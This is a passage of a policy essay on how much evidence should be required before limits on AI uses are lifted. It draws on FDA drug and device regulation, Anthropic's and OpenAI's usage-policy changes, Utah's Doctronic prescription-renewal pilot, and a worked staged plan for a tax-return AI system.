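A product's good reputation from one use can make people less demanding about the next. *Characteristics of Efficacy Evidence Supporting Approval of Supplemental Indications for Prescription Drugs in United States, 2005-14* (Wang and Kesselheim, 2015) examined 295 additions to drug labels. For about 30% of the entirely new indications, the company had tested its drug against another active treatment. For the rest, doctors knew that the drug had an effect but not whether it was better than what they already prescribed. About a third of the new indications rested on trials measuring outcomes patients would notice, such as survival or symptoms. The others relied on substitutes such as laboratory results.

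The evidence was even weaker when companies extended a drug to a new group of patients, nearly always children. Only about one in ten of those approvals involved a comparison with another active treatment. Weaker evidence is easier to defend in these cases because a disease often behaves similarly in adults and children. When it does, researchers need to establish the dose and safety in children but don't need to repeat every trial. Evidence from one group can support use in another if somebody can explain why the two should respond alike.

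Later indications also tend to have less therapeutic value. In *Therapeutic Value of First Versus Supplemental Indications of Drugs in US and Europe (2011-20)*, Vokinger and colleagues (2023) used European health bodies' ratings of how much a drug adds to existing treatment. Among FDA-approved indications with a rating, 41% of first indications and 34% of added ones were rated as having high value. The comparison is shaky because only about half of the added indications had a rating. But it makes sense that a company would start with the use where its drug does the most good.

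AI companies probably also start with the easiest uses. The tax company began with wages and bank interest because those returns are easy, so its record on them is weak evidence of how well it would handle dividends, and even weaker evidence for rental income. A low error rate on the first use is a reason to expect a good result on the next one, and perhaps to accept a slightly smaller test, but the test still has to include the new kind of return.

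### The Apple Watch and clozapine

In 2018 the FDA authorised heart-rhythm functions on the Apple Watch, including an alert for a possible irregular rhythm. The alert was for people without a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. In 2022 Apple received clearance for use in people with a diagnosis. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, presents this as a model for AI in a commentary summarised by Pharmaceutical Executive. Under this model, a developer enters through an existing route with a low-risk use, then uses what it learns on the market to expand.

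The order of events supports Gottlieb, but the 2022 clearance was for a different function. The earlier alert tells a person who feels healthy that something may be wrong. The later function estimates what share of the time someone with known atrial fibrillation spends in that rhythm. Apple had to compare those estimates with readings from an electrocardiogram patch that the same people wore. Healthy wearers couldn't have supplied that evidence, however long Apple had waited. Market experience had shown that people could use the watch and that its sensors worked, which helped with the later function but didn't replace the study.

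The FDA lifted a control on clozapine even though the drug hadn't changed. Clozapine is often the most effective drug for schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other treatment, but in a small share of patients it causes a dangerous fall in the white blood cells that fight infection. From 2015 a single national safety programme required doctors and pharmacies to get certified, and doctors to enrol each patient and submit blood counts. A pharmacy could refuse to dispense the drug if the paperwork was missing.

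The programme protected patients from one risk, but it also caused some to lose access to a drug they depended on and kept others from starting it. In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme's requirements were no longer necessary. In February 2025 the agency stopped expecting people to take part, and that June it formally removed the programme. The boxed warning and the recommended schedule of blood tests stayed on the label.

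The FDA stopped requiring doctors to report clozapine blood counts to a national registry because it had decided that they would do the tests anyway and that the registry's burdens now exceeded its benefits. It had not found the drug to be safer than people thought when it was approved in 1989. A review rule for AI could become unnecessary in the same way. If experienced reviewers catch only one in ten of the tax system's mistakes, the rule may prevent less harm than it causes by pricing people out of help. Somebody would have to measure the harm from keeping the rule and from lifting it, and continue monitoring afterwards, because people may gradually abandon a precaution that is no longer enforced, as doctors might stop ordering blood tests they no longer have to report.

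### How Anthropic changed its rules

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has published five versions of its usage policy since September 2023. The version that took effect on 6 June 2024 required a qualified professional to review Claude's advice and decisions in seven high-risk areas: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and journalism (using Claude to automatically generate content and publish it).

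In the September 2025 version, Anthropic kept journalism on the high-risk list and said that the requirements applied to output for consumers, not to dealings between businesses. In November 2026 it replaced the seven areas with eleven and dropped journalism. Rijo notes that automated content for publication is no longer on the list. Under this part of the policy, a news site may now publish articles written by Claude that no editor has read.

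The new wording suggests that Anthropic may have redrawn the high-risk category. That category now covers recommendations that affect a particular individual's health, rights, money or access to services, and most news articles don't make such recommendations. Models did improve between 2024 and 2026, so the change could also be a reliability limit that Anthropic lifted because Claude now makes fewer factual errors. Anthropic also added a section against networks of fake news sites. It addresses deliberate deception but not honest mistakes, which can still do serious harm, as when an automated article wrongly names somebody as a criminal.

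Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes the yearly revisions to the models' evolving capabilities and customer feedback, and describes most of the latest changes as clarifications. The policy contains no error rate for journalism or anything else, so a newspaper cannot tell from the deletion whether it can safely dismiss its fact-checkers.

Unlike in 2024, Anthropic also waives review for wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. The waiver doesn't cover a reduced payment or an approval with conditions. This is a sensible way to loosen a limit, because it keeps the check where a mistake would hurt the individual most and removes it where delay is the greater harm.

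The waiver makes monitoring harder, though, because reviewers now see only the refusals. Unless the insurer also samples approvals, nobody learns how often the system wrongly approves a claim. The waiver also wouldn't transfer well to tax, because the tax authority can later reclaim a large refund that looked wholly favourable to the client.

Several other changes went in the opposite direction or had little to do with errors:

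| Subject | June 2024 | November 2026 | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns | Not named, though "financial decisions" probably covered some tax advice | Named, with qualified review | Clearer wording |
| Who reviews | A qualified professional in the field | Somebody with suitable training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one | Practicality |
| Criminal justice | Claude may not make determinations | Claude may not make or suggest decisions | Values, or caution about influence |
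| Inferring emotions | Banned | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Mixed |
| Equipment that could injure someone | No separate requirements | Human control and independent limits | Customers now connect Claude to machines |

Anthropic has loosened some rules as Claude improved and tightened others. The policy gives no before-and-after measurement of Claude's reliability for any of these changes. Anthropic may have such measurements, but unless it publishes them with each change, customers can't tell whether it lifted a limit because of evidence or rewrote it for convenience.

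### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tried an approach much closer to the FDA's. A state office can suspend certain rules for a limited time so a company can test an AI service. Under one such agreement, a company called Doctronic lets its AI renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports that the 12-month agreement began in October 2025 and that the first renewals followed in December.

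The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the AI to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The AI can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients prove their identity and photograph the bottle or its label, and the AI checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health, and sends doubtful cases to a physician.

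The agreement has three phases. A physician reviews the AI's renewals for the first 250 patients before anything goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. In the third phase, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical policy journal, calls the pilot a measured step and its safeguards meaningful.

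Accounts of the first gate differ. Medical Economics (2026) describes it as 250 renewals in each class of drug. That is much stricter than 250 patients in total, and better, because 250 safe renewals of blood pressure tablets would show very little about antidepressants.

The agreement's benchmarks include how often physicians agree with the AI, how often it approves a request and how often a pharmacist asks for a physician, but the agreement sets no pass marks for them. A company could therefore complete 250 reviews with poor results and argue that it had finished the phase. Utah's later agreement with a company called Legion, which covers psychiatric medicines, does set pass marks. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements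 in the first phase and nine in the second.

In May 2026, Doctronic published results for the first five months of its pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

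The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If second physicians had also read the other 91%, they would presumably have questioned some of those. Doctronic would have missed Legion's 98% mark with either figure, though the two services cover different medicines and may count disagreements differently.

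The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might not know that anything was missing. Some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a critique by four researchers, who write that public documents don't show that the system has access to laboratory results. Under the agreement, the AI asks patients whether they have had the right tests, but patients may not know. A better review would give the physician the patient's full record and compare the physician's decision with the AI's.

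Later figures are less clear. Nonalgorithmic reports that the service received 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Physicians flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both reviewers disagreed with the AI on all 13. If the AI completed all of these, they made up more than 2% of its completed requests. The company reports no adverse events, and a disagreement doesn't mean a patient was harmed, but a few hundred renewals are far too few to detect a rare adverse event.

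The AI was also sometimes too cautious. Physicians thought 31% of the cases it refused to renew didn't need a physician. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the tuned system would be a new configuration, and the 91% agreement was measured on the old one. The additional approvals would all be cases the old one had been unsure about.

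Doctronic's original proposal had a similar weakness. It cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, but urgent care is a different use from renewals. Urgent care deals with new problems, such as a sore throat, whereas a renewal goes wrong when something has changed since the last appointment and nobody notices.

In spring 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, warning that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years if nobody assessed them. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That was a good answer for the first phase, but it didn't address the board's worry about later phases, when most patients would get renewals without a physician's review.

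The limit did hold for a while. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order, although the company expected to move to full automation soon. The state has since strengthened the evidence. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are checking the company's figures, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes a further round of pilots.

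One of the new uses is a first prescription for acne. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case. Utah was right to begin the new use with full review, because choosing a first treatment is a different task from renewing one that already works.

### What carries over to a new model

The tax company gathered its evidence on a model that its supplier may retire within a year. If the company had to discard all that evidence with every update, it would either test constantly or stop updating, but if it kept all of it, it would be claiming results for a system it had never tested.

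Suppose the old model gets 200 of 10,000 test returns wrong. On the same returns, the new model corrects 60 of those errors and makes 20 new ones, for a total of 160. The new model is clearly better overall. If the two models were equally good, the 80 returns that only one of them got right should divide about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 60 to 20 would occur about once in 100,000 tries. If the company had tested the models on two different sets of 10,000 returns, a gap as large as 200 errors to 160 would occur by chance about once in 30 tries. Testing both models on the same returns therefore gives much stronger evidence without extra testing.

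The 20 new errors still need attention. At 30,000 returns a month, the new model would spare about 180 clients an error and cause new errors for about 60 others. If the 60 old errors each cost a client $30 and the 20 new ones each cost $900, the new model is worse for clients, because it removes $1,800 of harm and adds $18,000. And if 12 of the 20 are serious, they alone exceed the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000.

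The company should run those 20 returns through the model several times, since some errors may come and go by chance. Then an expert should look for a common cause. If 15 of them involve interest forms from one bank, the company can send that bank's customers to a human preparer until it has fixed the fault. If the errors have nothing in common, the company has to decide whether it can accept them, using the weights it gave to different errors before the test. After any repair, it needs to test the model on returns it hasn't used before.

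Some of the earlier evidence still applies after the company changes models. The company still knows how accurate human preparers are, which errors cost clients most and how often people forget a savings account. But it can't rely on the old error rate, the record of the handover rule or the normal score on its nightly test, and it can't assume that reviewers will catch as many mistakes. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that replacing an AI system with a more accurate one can make the people who work with it perform worse, if the new system fails in places where they had learned to trust the old one. For example, a reviewer who knows that the old model misreads photographs will check the photographs and miss the new model's mistakes elsewhere.

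When an update is small, more of the evidence from the old version can carry over. If the new version gives a different answer on only 3 of 10,000 returns, the company can be 95% confident that the two versions differ on fewer than about 8 in 10,000. A difference that small would barely change an overall error rate of 2%, but it could use up most of the permitted rate of serious errors, which is 10 in 10,000. How much evidence carries over therefore depends on how strict the limit is as well as on how much the model changed.

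The company should also avoid changing the model and its permitted use at the same time. It can first use the new model for wages and interest, confirm that it does well there, and only then try it on dividends. If errors rise at the second step, dividends are the likely cause.

### A staged plan for the tax-return system

The tax company could reasonably follow Utah's three phases, with pass marks and dates added. The system will have passed its tests on prepared cases before the first phase. The plan below assumes that auditors find 80% of serious errors.

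| Stage | Who checks the returns | Evidence that opens the next stage | Decision date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Review before filing | A preparer checks every return before the client approves it | At most 1 serious error found in the system's drafts of 6,000 returns, and no missed handover among 300 clients whom it should pass on | 15 March 2027 |
| 2. Review after filing | The client approves and the system files. A preparer checks every return within a week | At most 3 serious errors found in 10,000 returns, and no cause that accounts for several of them | 30 November 2027 |
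| 3. Sampled audit | Experts check 5,000 random returns a month | The permission continues while the audit stays below its alarm, and the company renews it before each season | 30 November each year |

Passing either of the first two gates gives 95% confidence that serious errors affect fewer than 1 return in 1,000, provided the returns come from many different employers. The company could save money at the first gate by requiring 3,750 returns with no serious errors. But a system with only a fifth of the permitted error rate would pass that test about 55% of the time, because one serious error would fail it. Allowing one serious error in 6,000 returns raises that to about 75%, which matters because a gate should let most good systems through as well as stop bad ones.

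At the first stage, the company has to count errors in the system's draft before the preparer corrects it, because a later count would depend on how good the preparers are. It should also have a second preparer complete a few hundred of the returns from the client's documents without seeing the draft. This avoids the problem in Utah, where reviewers saw what the AI had chosen to collect.

In the second stage, clients rely on the system alone for the first time, so the permitted-use statement, which covers use without a reviewer, takes effect here. Checking afterwards is acceptable for tax because the company can usually correct a return before the April deadline and pay for any harm. At the permitted rate, about 10 of the 10,000 clients would have a serious error. This stage is harder to justify for medicines, since a week on the wrong tablets may do damage that a later review can't undo.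 For a use like that, the company should continue reviewing cases before the decision for longer and set the first gate much higher.

The filing season slows the plan. The second stage ends in mid-April, and the system's permission expires on 15 October 2027. By January 2028 the tax rules will have changed, and the model may have too. The company would enter the third stage only if the new configuration did at least as well as the old one on the same returns, if nobody found an unacceptable cause behind its new errors, and if it passed a separate test on the new rules. If the new configuration failed, the company could keep the old model with an updated calculator or return to reviewing every return.

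Clients with dividends would start at the first stage, even if clients with only wages and interest had reached the third. The system has to identify which dividends qualify for a lower tax rate, and its record contains no evidence that it can. The company could reuse what it knows about reading forms and forgetful clients, so preparation would take less time, but it would still need thousands of returns with dividends.

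The decision dates apply to whoever imposed the limit as well as to the company. By 30 November 2027, whoever imposed it should publish the results, say whether the limit will change and, if it won't, name the missing evidence. Anthropic already revises its policy about once a year and could do this for each of its reliability limits at the same time. If the date passes without a decision, the reviewer should stay, following American drug law, which stopped treating an official's silence as permission in 1962. But a missed date should be public, so that the company and its clients can ask why nobody looked at the evidence.

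## Permission on incomplete evidence, and its withdrawal

Under the staged plan, a preparer would check every return with dividends before filing until 6,000 of them had passed. The tax company might ask to skip that stage because its system had already done well on prepared dividend cases, and promise to supply the remaining evidence later. The FDA has accepted such promises from drug companies since 1992, and one of them took twelve years to resolve.

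### How accelerated approval works

*Accelerated approval* lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early measure, such as how often tumours shrink, before anyone knows whether patients live longer or better. This measure, called a *surrogate endpoint*, has to be reasonably likely to predict the real benefit. The company must then run a *confirmatory study* to test whether the drug provides that benefit.

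On 30 September 2026, the FDA withdrew its approval of Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy, because the confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The withdrawal didn't affect the drug's other approved use, as maintenance treatment alongside a second drug.

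Confirmatory studies are often finished late or never, according to RAPS's *Accelerated approval*. A 2022 NPR investigation, cited in BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’*, found that 42% of the outstanding studies were delayed by a year or more. A company that already sells the drug gains little by finishing a study that might end those sales.

Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* reports that some companies had not enrolled a single patient in their confirmatory trials, or even finalised a protocol, more than a year after approval. Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 2022, and the agency may now require the trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence* (2025) adds that the FDA can set the protocol, enrolment targets and completion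 date.

The 2022 law also sped up withdrawal. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists four grounds for the faster procedure: the company doesn't pursue the study diligently, the study fails to verify the benefit, other evidence shows the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the company distributes misleading promotional material. The FDA must invite public comment on a proposed withdrawal and publish its responses. It also intends to consult outside advisers when it considers withdrawing a drug, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*.

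The guidance explaining these powers has been slow too. Ropes & Gray's *Anything Worth Doing Is Worth Doing Right* (2024) notes that Congress wanted it by June 2024 and that the FDA issued a draft that December. Clinical Leader (2026) reported in May that there was still no final version.

### Avastin, Makena and Iressa

In February 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Avastin, Genentech's brand of bevacizumab, for advanced breast cancer. In the trial behind the decision, adding Avastin to chemotherapy delayed the cancer's growth by a median of about five and a half months, but patients did not live significantly longer. In two later trials the delay was only about one to three months, and survival did not improve. Some patients suffered severe high blood pressure, bleeding, heart failure or holes in the stomach or intestines.

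The FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to withdraw Avastin's approval for breast cancer, and the agency proposed doing so that December. Genentech asked for a hearing, where women with breast cancer testified that the drug was keeping them alive. Some of them may have been right, since a trial measures a drug's average effect and can't show what would have happened to one patient without it. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval in November 2011, 16 months after the vote. Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it off-label for breast cancer.

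Makena, an injected hormone meant to prevent premature birth, took much longer. The FDA approved it in February 2011 for women who had already had a premature baby. In the supporting trial, 37% of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The agency treated the rate of early births as a stand-in for the drug's aim, which was healthier babies.

Makena failed its confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, whose results came out in March 2019. About 11% of women in both groups gave birth before 35 weeks, and between 5% and 6% of babies in both groups died or had serious complications. The FDA's advisers then voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency proposed withdrawal in October 2020 and held a hearing in October 2022, where a new panel voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. Makena stayed on sale until the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023,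 four years after the trial results came out.

The researchers had started that trial in 2009, before the approval, so the 2022 rule that a study must be under way would not have prevented the delay. The delay arose partly because American doctors already prescribed the hormone, and few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo. Fewer than a quarter of the participants lived in the United States, and the drug's maker later argued that the trial had failed because it had enrolled too many lower-risk women abroad. Early permission had therefore made the trial harder to run and given the maker a way to dispute its result.

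In May 2003 the FDA approved Iressa, AstraZeneca's brand of gefitinib, for patients with advanced lung cancer whose other treatments had failed, because tumours shrank in about 10% of patients. In December 2004 a trial of 1,692 patients found median survival of 5.6 months on Iressa and 5.1 months on placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. In June 2005, six months later, the FDA limited the drug to patients who were already benefiting from it and to people in clinical trials.

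Iressa was easier to restrict than Makena, partly because a similar drug, Tarceva, had been shown to prolong survival and had reached the market a month before Iressa's bad result. Women who had used Makena had no other approved drug to turn to, and people defend a doubtful product harder when there is nothing to replace it.

In July 2015 the FDA approved Iressa again, but only for patients whose tumours had particular mutations in a gene called EGFR, and together with a test to identify them. Researchers had discovered in 2004 that tumours with certain EGFR mutations responded to the drug. In a trial published in 2009, Iressa roughly halved the risk of the cancer progressing, compared with chemotherapy, in patients with a mutation and nearly tripled it in patients without one.

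Makena's maker also looked for a group in which its drug worked, and the FDA didn't accept its argument. Anyone who searches enough subgroups of a failed study will probably find one with good results by luck. The argument based on the mutation was stronger because scientists could explain why the mutation mattered, doctors could test for it before treatment, and new trials confirmed the effect.

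The same applies to AI. Suppose the tax software gets dividends wrong because it misreads one stockbroker's statements. The company could reasonably ask to continue serving clients of other brokers, because the software can recognise that broker's statements and turn away clients who submit them. But the company should first confirm the explanation on tax returns it didn't use to find the problem's cause.

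### Accepting more uncertainty before release

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative AI devices and rely more on monitoring after sale. Crowell & Moring say the question arises because a device is hard to test when its outputs vary and its underlying model may change. The agency's TEMPO pilot programme already lets some companies collect data from real patients without first obtaining authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

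Innolitics, a consultancy, proposed such a trade to the FDA's advisers in 2024. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a model and one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring, it says, continues as the product changes and catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the proposal, but its point about versions is good, since a developer may replace its model several times during a long trial.

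In 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association suggests that a detailed monitoring plan could speed up clearance.

The main objection is that the follow-up promised in exchange for earlier approval often doesn't happen. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of the studies the FDA had ordered after approval were behind schedule or overdue. When the agency asked how to monitor AI devices, industry groups opposed universal requirements after sale, while patients wanted stronger reporting, according to MedTech Dive. If companies get easier entry and then defeat the monitoring, patients get less evidence. In November 2026 the Coalition for Health AI urged the FDA to keep rigorous review before sale and strengthen surveillance, according to the headline of its comment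 in Targeted News Service.

Lenz points out that existing guidance from the FDA's device centre already allows data collected after sale to fill gaps in the evidence of effectiveness, but says that in her firm's experience the centre has been reluctant to allow this. She adds that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The centre's caution is understandable, because the faster withdrawal procedure of 2022 covers drugs and biological products but not devices, so the agency can't easily remove a device once it is on the market.

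The value of early permission depends on how quickly regulators can withdraw it. Suppose a use has an 80% chance of working, and each month it does one unit of good if it works and one unit of harm if it doesn't. If a study would take 12 months, permitting the use now brings the benefit forward by 12 months. But if the study shows that the use doesn't work, the harm continues until somebody withdraws permission.

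| What happens | Expected gain from early permission | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The study takes 12 months, and withdrawal takes 1 more | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| The study takes 12 months, and withdrawal takes 48 more, as with Makena | 9.6 | 12.0 |
| The study slips to 36 months because the company already has its sales, and withdrawal takes 1 more | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| As in the first row, but the harm is five times as large | 9.6 | 13.0 |

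Permission on incomplete evidence is well worthwhile in the first row and a bad idea in the second, though the product and the study are the same. The last row shows why such permission suits tax returns better than insulin doses. The calculation leaves out who bears the loss. The first users carry most of the risk, while later users get a better-tested product, so the first users should know that the evidence is incomplete.

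### Early permission for an AI use

Benchmark scores, experts' ratings of a system's answers, and the rate at which reviewers agree with it are all kinds of surrogate endpoints. They stand in for what users ultimately want, such as paying the right tax or recovering from an illness.

How well an early measure predicts the outcome depends on the task. A tax client mostly needs a correct return from complete documents, so a test on prepared returns is a fairly good predictor, and its main gap is the forms that clients forget. Therapists' ratings of a chatbot's replies are much less closely tied to whether its users become less depressed. In the Oxford study of medical advice, the models' scores when tested alone were a poor guide to how well people did with the models' help. Anyone granting early permission based on a measure should first check whether earlier systems that scored better on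 it also produced better results for users. Without that check, the measure doesn't yet qualify as reasonably likely to predict the outcome.

Early permission also needs a reason not to wait for fuller evidence. The FDA reserves it for serious conditions, where people can die waiting. In the tax example, the company might cite clients who can't afford a preparer, but not its own launch date.

Suppose the system gets early permission to prepare returns with dividends for 10,000 clients in the 2028 filing season, without a reviewer. The confirmatory duty could require the company to enrol 6,000 of those clients in a study. After filing, independent preparers would interview each of the 6,000, ask about forgotten income and prepare the return again without seeing the system's version. They would then count the system's serious errors. The company would deposit the preparers' fees before the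 season starts, so that it couldn't spend the money on something else, such as advertising.

The cap on clients gives the company a reason to finish, because it can't take on more clients until the results are in. The cap also limits the damage. At a serious error rate of 1%, ten times the permitted rate, 10,000 clients would suffer about 100 serious errors.

The company has to keep the same configuration for the whole season, or the study will describe a mixture of systems. If it must fix a fault, the preparers should report the returns before and after the fix separately. A study of a use such as therapy also needs a control group, which the researchers should recruit before the product is widely available, to avoid the trouble that Makena's researchers had.

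The withdrawal rule belongs in the permission itself, before anyone has clients or revenue to protect:

- *Delay*: if the company hasn't enrolled 1,000 clients by 1 March 2028, it accepts no more clients with dividends until it has.
- *Suspension*: if the monthly audit sets off its alarm, or anyone finds a fault that causes serious errors, a preparer checks every dividend return from the next day. Nobody has to prove first that the system is unfit.
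- *Result*: the company publishes the study by 31 October 2028. If the preparers find two or more serious errors, the reviewer returns.
- *Misleading claims*: the company loses the permission if it advertises the dividend service as proven while the study is running.
- *Appeal*: the company can object in writing within 30 days, but the reviewer stays in place until somebody independent decides.

The last rule matters most when the company disagrees with the result. Makena stayed on sale while its maker prepared for a hearing, so the company could keep selling it for as long as the dispute lasted. Under the tax rule, disputing a result costs the company money, so it will probably raise only objections it thinks it can win.

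### Permissions that lapse

An ordinary drug approval stands until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it. The European Union's conditional approval for medicines lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it. AI permissions could follow either model.

The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the preparers in the dividend study catch 80% of serious errors. If the system made such errors at exactly the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, the preparers would find about five in 6,000 returns. Finding none or one would give 95% confidence that the system is better than the limit, and finding ten or more would give 97.5% confidence that it is worse. A count from two to nine would not show either with that confidence. In that range, a permission that lapses would end, while one that stands until someone proves the system unfit would continue.

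| True rate of serious errors | Found on average | Chance of ending a permission that lapses | Chance of ending a permission that stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1 | 25% | Almost none |
| 0.1% (the limit) | 5 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 0.2% | 10 | Over 99% | 49% |
| 0.3% | 14 | Over 99% | 91% |

If permission stands by default, a system that makes twice as many serious errors as allowed would still keep it about half the time. If permission lapses by default, nearly all the bad systems would lose it, but so would a quarter of the very good ones in the first row. A larger study would make both rules more accurate, and a good system that failed by bad luck could repeat the test with a reviewer in place.

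Lapsing seems better for early permission. The company received permission on incomplete evidence and promised to complete it, so it should lose the permission if the evidence stays incomplete. Once a study has confirmed a use, the case for lapsing is weaker. Customers rely on the use, evidence supports it, and ending the permission just because the authority was late would do more harm than good. But a confirmed permission still needs an expiry date, because the model and the tax rules will change. Renewal could require only a fresh benchmark and a year of audits below the alarm threshold. If the company submits these on time and the authority is late, a single 60-day extension would be fair.

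Expiry dates can also turn into a formality. If an authority has 500 permissions to renew every November, it will probably approve most of them without reading much. Staggering the dates would help, as would spending more time on the uses where an error would do the most harm.

### Switching a system off

Withdrawing an AI system can be much easier than withdrawing a drug. When the FDA revoked Avastin's breast cancer use, hospitals still stocked the drug for other cancers. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can block dividend returns for every client in an afternoon without changing the rest of the product. It can also restore the older version or bring back the reviewer, so clients still get their returns.

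The business around the system is harder to restore. Suppose the tax company dismisses its reviewers after two good seasons, and the alarm goes off in March, when the company handles 30,000 returns a month. If a preparer can review 400 a month, the company needs 75 preparers in the busiest season, when other firms want them too. It will have a strong reason to dispute the alarm, and whoever enforces the rule will worry about 30,000 people missing the April deadline.

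The permission should therefore require a fallback for as long as it lasts. The company could keep a contract with a firm of preparers, or take on no more clients than it could pass on in a bad month. It should test the arrangement once a year by sending the preparers a day's returns without warning. The fallback would reduce the savings from dropping the reviewer, but without one, withdrawing the permission might be too disruptive to be practical.

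Other organizations will depend on the system as well. A payroll provider might build it into its own app, or a charity might close its free tax clinic because clients no longer come. Individual users can also become attached. In August 2025 OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after many of them complained. OpenAI didn't remove the model because of a failed study, but users would have complained just as much if it had.

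The FDA's handling of Iressa suggests a compromise for such cases. The agency barred most new patients from the drug at once but let those who were benefiting continue. A developer could likewise refuse new customers immediately and give existing ones a fixed period to change their arrangements. A person would have to check the output during that period, because otherwise the delay would only prolong the harm.

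Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can stop recommending the model, but it can't take back the copies or make everyone switch to a corrected version. Regulators can still withdraw permission for a tax company's product built on such a model, because the permission belongs to the product and the company can switch it off. But they can do little about someone who runs the model at home and prepares the neighbours' tax returns with it. A developer therefore can't honestly offer future withdrawal in exchange for early permission if it releases the weights. For any use that depends on the model alone, it needs the stronger evidence before it publishes them.

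## Who should set and lift the limits

On 30 November 2027 someone has to decide whether the tax company may keep working without a reviewer. That could be the developer of the underlying model, whose usage policy originally required the reviewer, the tax company, as the developer's customer, a public regulator, or an independent body that tests and certifies products.

| Who decides | What it knows | What it gains from a wrong answer | How others can hold it to account |
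|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, and its failures across many customers | More sales if it lifts a limit too early, less liability if it keeps one too long | Lawsuits, lost customers, publication of its evidence |
| Customer | The real cases, the users and the cost of a mistake | Savings on reviewers, or a capability it wants quickly | Contracts, courts, and voters if it is a government |
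| Regulator | Results from many companies, if the law lets it demand them | Less blame, because people notice a bad product more than a missing one | Legislators, courts, deadlines |
| Independent certifier | The results of its own tests | Repeat business from the companies it passes | Accreditation, liability, surprise checks of its work |

### OpenAI's application review

OpenAI once required companies that built products on its models to submit each one for approval. The changelog in its usage policies goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. In March it added detailed requirements for individual cases, and by November it was listing the uses it would almost always approve.

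On 25 October 2022 OpenAI dropped the wait for companies that complied with its policies. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their products and said it would look for violations with both automated and manual monitoring. A post on its developer forum, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes the company's explanation that monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after it dropped the registration requirement.

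That explanation makes more sense for misuse than for unreliability. Software can often recognise a request for spam from the text alone, but it usually can't tell that a summary of somebody's legal position is wrong. By ending the review, OpenAI gave up its chance to ask a company for evidence that its product worked. The changelog doesn't mention error rates, though, so OpenAI may not have asked for such evidence under the old review. A team reading applications by hand probably couldn't have kept up with the number of products companies now build.

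OpenAI has since brought back approval for a few uses. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that provide access to its models. OpenAI's *Changelog* for software developers describes separate approval for models that help with authorised security testing. Most of these checks seem to concern who the customer is and how they plan to use the model. A company still doesn't have to show OpenAI anything before selling an ordinary business product that makes too many mistakes.

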